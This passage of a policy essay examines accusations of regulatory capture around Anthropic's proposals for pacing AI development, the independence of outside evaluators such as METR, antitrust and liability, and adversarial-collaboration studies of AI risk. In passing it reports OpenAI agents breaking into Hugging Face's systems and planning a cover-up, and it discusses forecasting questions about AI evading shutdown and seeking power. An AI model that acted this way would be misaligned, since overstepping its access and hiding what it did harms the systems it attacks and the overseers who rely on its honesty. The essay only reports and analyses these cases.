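Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators and asked governments to require them at other companies. Amodei expected criticism and noted that people had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture because it supports regulation.

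He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A supporter may see this as the solution to the familiar problem that no company wants to slow down alone, while a critic may see a leading company asking its rivals not to overtake it.

A slowdown's design determines how much it would protect the leader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's models score 100 on some measure of capability, a rival's score 80, and both improve by 20 points a year. If a law limits everyone to 10 points a year, the rival stays 20 points behind and needs two years, instead of one, to reach the leader's present level. But if the law makes everyone stop at 110 until evaluators approve their safeguards, the leader stops after six months and the rival can catch up over the next year. Amodei's essay contains elements of both designs.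 He proposes limiting the rate of progress, but he also says that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it.

### The replies from Sacks and Karpf

David Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that, since they are the frontier, they could most easily prevent superintelligence by agreeing among themselves not to create it. But he told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking the government for an approval process that would replace product liability. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he added, it would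 be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks doesn't think the danger justifies the alarm. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said "this is becoming a panic". Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, is more generous to Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and thinks all three proposals could be good ideas in principle. But he argues that each benefits Anthropic, that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone selling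 shares to the public.

Karpf mainly objects that monitoring fails unless a government enforces it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires them, and that the banks fear enormous fines. Without such enforcement, he expects the industry to capture its monitors. He compares the proposal to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

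The Enron case suggests that requiring audits isn't enough by itself. American law already required companies like Enron to have their accounts audited, but Enron chose and paid its auditor, Andersen. A law that made every AI developer hire an evaluator would leave this weakness in place if each developer could choose its own, as the companies that signed the Joint Commitment can.

Karpf also says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. That doesn't fit the record well, since Amodei asked in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and in September he asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. Karpf has a stronger case when he says that Amodei wants everyone to have to do what Anthropic already does. Such a rule would require less change from Anthropic than from its rivals. But someone who sincerely believed in a practice would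 also adopt it first and then ask for a law, so this pattern can't show whether Amodei's motive is profit or safety.

Karpf grants that Amodei has good intentions, but his argument relies mostly on a prediction. He writes that history shows how things turn out when an industry shapes its own regulation, so evidence from other industries bears directly on his argument. Responsible Care is evidence for his view, while the example of the nuclear industry's inspectors suggests that peers can monitor each other effectively when a regulator backs them. Someone who shared Pettit's principle would object to Amodei's power even if the history were reassuring.

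### Is METR independent?

Sacks and Karpf both doubt that METR can check Anthropic. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson. Karpf relies on Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has.

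METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises the candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard. METR also helped write Anthropic's first policy, so when it checks the company against later versions, it is judging a system it helped design.

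Capture does not require bribery. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see problems as the industry does because they belong to the same social circles, admire the same people and want their respect. An honest evaluator may give a company the benefit of the doubt in this way without noticing.

Pay could have a similar effect. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator with the same skills who earned $80,000 would be sitting beside people who earned five times as much, and would eventually apply to join them. Raising evaluators' pay to match could solve that problem, but it would create another if the money came from Anthropic's investors.

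METR's reports are less deferential than these ties might suggest. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, METR publicly questioned the company's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. A captured evaluator would probably have been gentler. Still, outsiders can't tell whether METR softened or left out other criticisms.

The complaints about staffing and authority are harder to answer. METR had only about two and a half full-time staff on its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and the company's redactions removed most of the assessment's key evidence. METR also could not order the company to slow down.

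It therefore helps to separate willingness to criticise from power to compel. METR has shown some willingness and has almost no power. Several changes would help with both:

| Weakness | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The company chooses its evaluator | A public body assigns one |
| The company or its investors pay | Developers pay a compulsory levy into a common fund |
| Evaluators may want jobs at the company | A waiting period before they can accept one |
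| The company can withdraw access | A legal right of access |
| Evaluators can only advise | A regulator has to respond to their findings |

Nearly all these remedies need a law. Karpf might welcome them, since he wants the government's force behind any monitoring. Sacks has the same doubt about METR, but a public body with power over releases would be close to the approval process he rejects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that embedded evaluators had begun working with Anthropic and included them among five principles for binding legislation. A law based on those principles could remove Anthropic's power to withdraw access, although who appoints and pays the evaluators would matter more than the principle.

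### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The usual example is a cartel that cuts production to raise prices. Developers who agreed to improve their models more slowly could save money on research and worry less about losing customers, while customers paid the same for products that improved more slowly.

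Four consumers brought a class action on this basis on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that they want triple damages and an injunction. Their case relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

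The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because a court could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still rule against the AI companies. In 1978 engineers defended a professional rule against competing on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition. The AI companies can argue that their case is different, or that working together on safety isn't an agreement to slow down.

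Companies are much safer asking the government for rules than agreeing on them privately. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railways hadn't broken the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, even if they wanted to destroy the competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the AI plaintiffs accept a similar distinction and say they don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. So American law generally permits the lobbying that Stigler described, while a private agreement may be illegal even if it protects the public.

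Sacks told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence. Each company may slow down on its own, but an agreement to do so can break the law. Five days after Constantin reported his remarks, the plaintiffs sued over something similar.

People disagree about how much protection the companies need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect the companies from competition. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies can already do more than the debate suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

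The wording of any antitrust waiver would be good evidence about motives. Customers lose little when two companies share a way of detecting when a model deceives its testers. They lose more when companies agree not to release anything before March, though a regulator might approve that agreement if the danger were serious. But companies have no obvious safety reason to discuss prices, customers or which markets each will enter. A waiver that covered those subjects would support the accusation that the companies are forming a cartel, while one that expired after a year and required an official to be present and the results to be published would weaken it.

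### Liability as common ground

Sacks and Karpf agree most on making companies pay for the harm their products cause. Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline developers. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could do much more to hold the industry liable. Sacks would rely more on lawsuits after harm occurs, whereas Khan and Karpf want a public agency to act more aggressively.

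Erickson also argues that audits put small companies at a competitive disadvantage. An audit costs much the same whatever the size of the company, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A $5 million audit would take a quarter of a start-up's $20 million annual revenue, but only 0.01 percent of a large company's $50 billion. Erickson finds it suspicious that Amodei's essay doesn't mention product liability.

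Liability also avoids some of the problems of capture. Nobody has to trust a company's own tests or an evaluator who shares its offices, because the case starts with an injury and goes before a judge who usually has no ties to the industry. Liability can also cover harms that the frameworks leave out, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. These advantages may be why it appeals to people with such different views of government.

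But liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, or 1 percent of its value. A $50 billion safeguard that removes the risk would be worth buying for society but not for the company. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability also does little about discrimination when each victim has lost too little to justify a lawsuit, or doesn't know that an AI system rejected her.

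A country can have both liability and an approval process, though Sacks presents them as alternatives. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 Europe will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove the developer was careless. The EU's AI Act will continue to apply to the same developers. Sacks's worry that approval could replace liability has some basis in American law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred many state-law claims against its manufacturer. Congress could prevent this by stating in an AI law that approval is no defence against a lawsuit. That would leave Sacks with his other objections, such as the burden on smaller companies.

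### Two opposite charges

"Capture" covers two accusations. One is that large companies want rules that shut out their rivals. The other is that they make promises in order to avoid regulation. Someone who believes the first will want fewer rules, or different ones, while someone who believes the second will usually want stricter ones.

That September, critics with different politics accused AI companies of trying to shut out rivals. Erickson compared the companies to the airlines, whose regulator, he says, approved no new major carrier in 40 years. He argued that a federal approval process would protect Anthropic from start-ups and from Meta, whose open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The writer Cory Doctorow, no ally of the industry's conservative critics, makes a similar point in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026). He argues that AI companies lose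 money on every new customer and more with each generation of models, and summarises their strategy as "If you can't impose switching costs, just eliminate the competition." If customers can easily leave for a rival, a moratorium would spare every company the cost of competing to build the next generation. However, Karpf reports that Anthropic had just made a profit two quarters in a row, so Doctorow's account may fit some developers better than others.

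The suspicion continued into October. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argued that Anthropic can't afford to lose the industry's "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reported that critics warned the safety push would sideline American companies that favour open-source models.

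In the academic paper *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can keep rules away by using evaluations, alignment techniques and open-source releases to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They argue that companies can also use encryption or artificial data to move their handling of personal data outside existing privacy rules. The technology may protect people and still serve this purpose. Their explanation of how such influence could work can't show how much law it has prevented. Their inclusion of open-source releases also complicates the charge of capture, because other critics treat open-source companies as its victims.

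Timothy Noah took a position between the two in The New Republic, a progressive magazine. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The evidence for the two accusations differs:

| | Rules that shut out rivals | Promises that keep rules away |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Companies have asked for an antitrust exemption and for rules that resemble their own practices | Several companies opposed SB 1047, the strictest Californian bill |
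| Change in the rules | No waiver or federal approval process so far, and SB 53 spares smaller developers | A veto of SB 1047 and a weaker RAISE Act |
| Loss to the public | Mostly a forecast, apart from the consumers' allegation of slower improvement | Depends on how much good the stronger bills would have done |

The accusation that the companies are shutting out rivals is so far mainly a warning about laws that might pass. It could still come true, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires an actual change in the rules. The Joint Commitment, the companies' greatest joint success in Washington, contains no approval process. Zuckerberg, who drafted it, runs the company that Erickson thinks such a process would hurt most.

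There is better evidence that companies have kept stricter rules away, since they openly lobbied against strong bills that later failed or were scaled back. Companies probably did weaken the law, but it is much less clear that their voluntary frameworks did. The experiments on forestalling in other industries can't settle that question for AI. It would take evidence that a governor or legislator relied on the frameworks.

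### A bill that invites both charges

A company can also use one law both to shut out rivals and to keep strict rules away, as the reaction to a leaked draft showed in October. Anthropic had written the draft, a federal AI safety bill that was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. Sacks thought some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but he also thought the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

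Mowshowitz, who fears an AI catastrophe far more than Sacks does, disliked the bill for a different reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the bill as a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposal, and as stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, he was asking whether the bill's flaws were as bad as strong capture, not just whether Anthropic could have written a better bill.

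Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the low threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 would miss most of the company's own 2026 models, while one of 10^25 would be more likely to include them. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25 to identify models presumed to pose a systemic risk. But as computing gets cheaper, many more companies will exceed that threshold.

Congress could address much of this by combining the threshold with a minimum revenue, as SB 53 does. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would then be exempt however much computing power it used. This would weaken the accusation that the rules exist to keep start-ups out, and Sacks's remark suggests it might change his verdict on parts of the bill. Safety advocates would have to accept that a small company with a dangerous model might escape the rules.

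An exemption for small firms wouldn't help Meta or other large companies with open models. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can remove many of the safeguards. A rule that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore burden open developers most. Their competitors would gain, but the rule also has a real safety justification. A legislator would have to compare the added danger of open models with their value, and she couldn't do that by looking at the motives of the companies that support the rule.

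### Sincere and self-interested

Erickson offers circumstantial evidence that the September panic was planned. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon announced his resignation, and the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. This suggests that Coxon planned his publicity and that people in AI safety know each other, but it doesn't show that Anthropic arranged it. The publicity could also have hurt Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares when Coxon accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Erickson himself mentions a report that the company would list a backlash against AI as a risk to investors.

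Alexander thinks that theories of a corporate plot are clearly false. He points to researchers without company ties who share the worry, and argues that the leaders who now warn about AI said the same things before they had AI companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. Those earlier warnings are good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to protect their profits. They are weaker evidence that the details of their current proposals are free of self-interest, because someone who has sincerely feared AI for twenty years can still prefer the version of a law that suits her company.

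Cowen combines the two explanations. He agrees with the economist Alex Tabarrok that the standard model of capture doesn't apply to the AI companies. He thinks Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won, and that each distrusts the others. He concludes that people should believe them when they claim to be acting for the good of humanity, even though doing so also serves their selfish interests. Cowen's account makes the executives more sympathetic, but it would do little to reassure anyone who follows Pettit, because executives who are certain of their own good intentions may see less need for anyone to be able to overrule them.

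Support for binding law is better evidence of sincerity when the law would hurt the company. Suppose Anthropic would make a profit of 10 with no law, 12 if everyone had to pay for audits it already has, and 7 if the government could block its models. A company that cared only about profit would support the audits and oppose the power to block models. Amodei has publicly supported both. In November he also supported speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. These could restrict Anthropic severely if its research is speeding up as much as METR thinks. But an essay is easy to publish. The bills the company's lobbyists support, and the clauses they try to remove, are better evidence of what it would accept.

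The economist Bruce Yandle used Sunday bans on alcohol sales in the American South to show how a self-interested group can support a law that others want for moral reasons. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the bans shut down their legal competitors for a day. Andreessen used the comparison in 2023 to attack calls for AI regulation. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether a ban reduces drunkenness, but they give a legislator a reason to look for clauses that help bootleggers without reducing drinking, and to ask whether she could enforce the ban against them too.

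The same approach works for Amodei's proposals. A legislator can keep the embedded evaluators but have a public body appoint them, let companies discuss safety but not prices, exempt small firms, and preserve the right to sue. If Anthropic still supported the bill after those changes, it would be harder to believe that it wanted only to protect itself. Someone who thinks no private company should set the limits for everyone else would care less about Anthropic's reaction than about whether the government could now overrule the company.

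## Studies that bring opponents together to find what divides them

Arguments about capture often consist of one side explaining the other's motives. A few researchers have instead persuaded opponents to work together and name the evidence that would change their minds, a method called adversarial collaboration. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) describes it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. In one example, *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025), researchers used two studies of 6,181 people in the United States to test three rival hypotheses about how politics affects people's willingness to change a belief when they see evidence.

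Opponents can agree on earlier events that would make them more or less worried that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, estimate how likely those events are, and wait to see which ones happen. Nobody can run an experiment on the catastrophe itself.

### Two groups and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, tried this in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which AI specialists gave much higher odds of catastrophe than "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record on short-term predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either side. Alexander and other readers suspected that the participants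 had never properly absorbed each other's arguments.

For the new project, FRI picked 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, made the first recommendations for this group.

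The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and find cruxes.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant at 25 percent. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. Each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

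### How FRI scored a crux

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen.

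A good crux needs a real chance of going either way, and the answer has to matter. FRI combined these requirements in a score called the value of information:

**VOI = P(C) × D(yes) + (1 − P(C)) × D(no)**

P(C) is the chance that the event happens, and D is how far the person's estimate of catastrophe would move after each answer. When the estimate moves from q to p, D is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D is much larger for a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent than for a rise from 15 to 15.1 percent.

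Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 percent. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28 percent if that happened and lower it to 15.7 percent if it didn't. By this measure, she would learn about 2 percent as much from finding out whether it happened as from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe was coming. That is close to the typical score of the concerned group's best questions.

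The table shows six of the questions, with each group's median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics, concerned | Sceptics' estimate of catastrophe: if yes, if no | Concerned group's estimate: if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1%, 25% | 1%, 0.10% | 25%, 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 5%, 30% | 1%, 0.02% | 28%, 16.7% |
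| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3%, 20% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 6%, 32.4% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive model after it seeks power | 5%, 30% | 0.20%, 0.12% | 30%, 17.8% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20%, 10% | 0.12%, 0.10% | 20%, 23.8% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 10%, 80% | 0.10%, 0.10% | 21%, 21% |

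Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. If the safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change at all.

Compulsory testing made no difference to the median estimate in either group. The participants may still have thought testing was useful. A government might require it because AI had become more dangerous, and that added danger could offset the benefit of the tests.

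FRI also calculated how much closer the answer to each question would bring a sceptic and a concerned participant. The METR question did best, and was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair, called Blake and Yael, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise and widen the gap to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would fall and the gap would shrink to about 19. Averaged over both outcomes, the METR question would close about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

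### Agreement about the very long run

The groups were much closer on some longer-term questions:

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

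Much of the disagreement is therefore about when things will go wrong. The groups also differed on how likely AI is to develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did many large mammals. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader objected that this may not be a general difference in worldview, because the concerned group might rely on long theoretical arguments only when discussing AI. Another suggested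 that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they normally prefer. The institute could test both suggestions by asking the same people about an unrelated dispute.

The large gap in probabilities may matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent chance that most of humanity dies as to a 25 percent chance. That sceptic disagrees with the concerned group about the size of the risk, but within that range the factual disagreement doesn't change what they think governments should do.

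### What has happened to the cruxes

At least one question now has an answer in substance, because a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the listed mathematical problems, in November 2026. Under FRI's rules, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy would still have to confirm that AI supplied the key pieces of the solution. The sceptics had thought such a result more likely than the concerned group had. But by FRI's measure the question is a poor crux, because its answer would barely change the typical participant's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in either group.

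The METR question is still open, since METR doesn't appear to have concluded that AI has all three abilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and planned a cover-up, but staff could have switched them off. If METR announced that finding, the 2023 answers suggest that the median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent, while the median concerned participant would stay at about 25 percent. The concerned group's estimate would be about 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times, but the gap would still be about 24 percentage points.

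The question about disabling a power-seeking model is harder to judge. FRI's examples of power-seeking include unprompted cyberattacks, which fits what the agents did. Afterwards OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Whether that counts as trying to disable the system depends on a definition that FRI's wording doesn't settle. The federal government doesn't yet require testing before deployment, though the deadline is still years away.

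No one seems to have asked the same 22 people again, so it isn't clear whether these events changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a different panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. That impact could be good or bad, so this doesn't show that superforecasters have become more afraid of extinction.

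The record so far also doesn't show whether to believe the superforecasters or the experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts did come closer on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

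### Opponents who agreed on policies

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) reports a simpler exercise between two groups with opposite expectations. Three people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* listed what they could all accept. They made no numerical forecasts.

They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, so training alone can't guarantee safety. They also thought AI could matter as much as the internet while still failing at some routine tasks at the end of the decade. Kapoor and colleagues supported these policies:

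- keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own
- requiring developers to be open about what they are doing
- having independent auditors check them
- building governments' capacity to track AI
- preventing AI from improving itself without anyone monitoring it
- helping useful AI spread through the economy

In the introduction to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two sides still disagree about the future. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual growth.

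The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* sets out the *AI 2027* side's objections in more detail. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI safely without aligning it. These are disputes about facts, mostly forecasts. It also rejects the idea that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", which is partly a dispute about a definition. It objects to giving speculative or distant risks a low priority. That dispute is partly about values, because people can agree on how uncertain a danger is and still disagree about how much to spend on it.

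In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The joint article suggests that people may be able to support the same audit without one. Someone who expects an explosion of AI research wants auditors to notice it, while someone who expects AI to be an ordinary technology may want them to catch ordinary failures. But most of the agreed policies are much less burdensome than a long pause, on which the five would probably disagree. They also chose to write about common ground, so the length of their list doesn't show how much they agree overall.

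### Who was missing

No published exercise of this kind appears to include accelerationists or prominent AI ethics critics. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to the ethics critics, since they used to write mainly about AI's present and near-term effects. Koçak and colleagues compared "doomers" with "boomers", whose optimism resembles the accelerationists', but analysed separate podcast interviews, so the two sides never had to answer each other or agree on a test.

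These studies also barely cover voluntary frameworks. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project concerned the size of the risk, and the joint article covered AI policy in general. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a more relevant survey from 2026, in which experts, superforecasters and the public were asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. But even a perfect forecast of that date wouldn't show whether the frameworks had hastened or delayed the restriction.

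The participants were volunteers, and FRI selected them partly for being good collaborators. People who refuse to talk to their opponents may disagree for different reasons. FRI also chose the two groups because their views were far apart, so the gap between them doesn't represent the range of opinion among experts.

Some of the answers were also unstable. FRI asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that if it did, the risk of catastrophe would rise to 37 percent. When the group had about an hour to consider a nearly identical question, the median answer was 17 percent, lower than the group's original estimate. The concerned participants also tended to say that new policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers had begun to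 pay attention.

### Dated questions about frameworks

A similar project on frameworks could recruit three people from each of the four camps and let each camp nominate its own members. A funder without ties to AI companies or safety groups would help, since many ethics critics might refuse to take part otherwise. Before making any forecasts, participants would agree on what each question means and who settles disputed answers. They could start with these:

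| Question | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2027, will an outside evaluator confirm that a developer postponed a release by at least 30 days because the model didn't yet meet its framework? | Whether frameworks change conduct |
| By 31 December 2027, will an auditor hired under the Joint Commitment publish a finding that a company's controls failed? | Whether auditors chosen by the companies are willing to criticise them |
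| By 31 December 2028, will Congress have passed a law, now in force, that requires outside audits of frontier developers? | Whether voluntary promises lead to binding law |

The evaluator in the delay question would need to record the planned release date before anyone ran the tests. If no evaluator had access to that date, the organisers should cancel the question instead of counting it as a "no". A "no" to the question about auditors would be hard to interpret, because the controls might have worked or the auditors might have been timid. A new law could result from an election or an accident rather than from the frameworks. Participants should therefore say beforehand how much each answer would change their view of the frameworks' effects.

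They should also give two numbers each time, one for what they believe and one for their verdict on the frameworks. The earlier worked example shows why. Suppose that the safety advocate, the ethics critic and the accelerationist all see an even chance that frameworks make a law slightly more likely (d = +0.1) or much less likely (d = −0.4). They also agree that Congress has a 25 percent chance of passing the audit law. If it does, they will all raise the chance of the favourable effect on legislation to 80 percent, and if it doesn't, they will all lower it to 40 percent. With the invented weights from that example, their average scores for the framework would be:

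| | Now | If Congress passes the law | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocate | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Ethics critic | −2.75 | 0.25 | −3.75 |
| Accelerationist | 0.4 | −2 | 1.2 |

If the law passes, the safety advocate and the accelerationist move from mild agreement to opposite sides, although they have learned the same thing and drawn the same factual conclusion. The ethics critic comes to support the framework, but her score stays 4.25 points below the safety advocate's whatever Congress does. All three agree about the facts throughout, but an organiser who looked only at their verdicts would think that the question had failed to bring anyone together.
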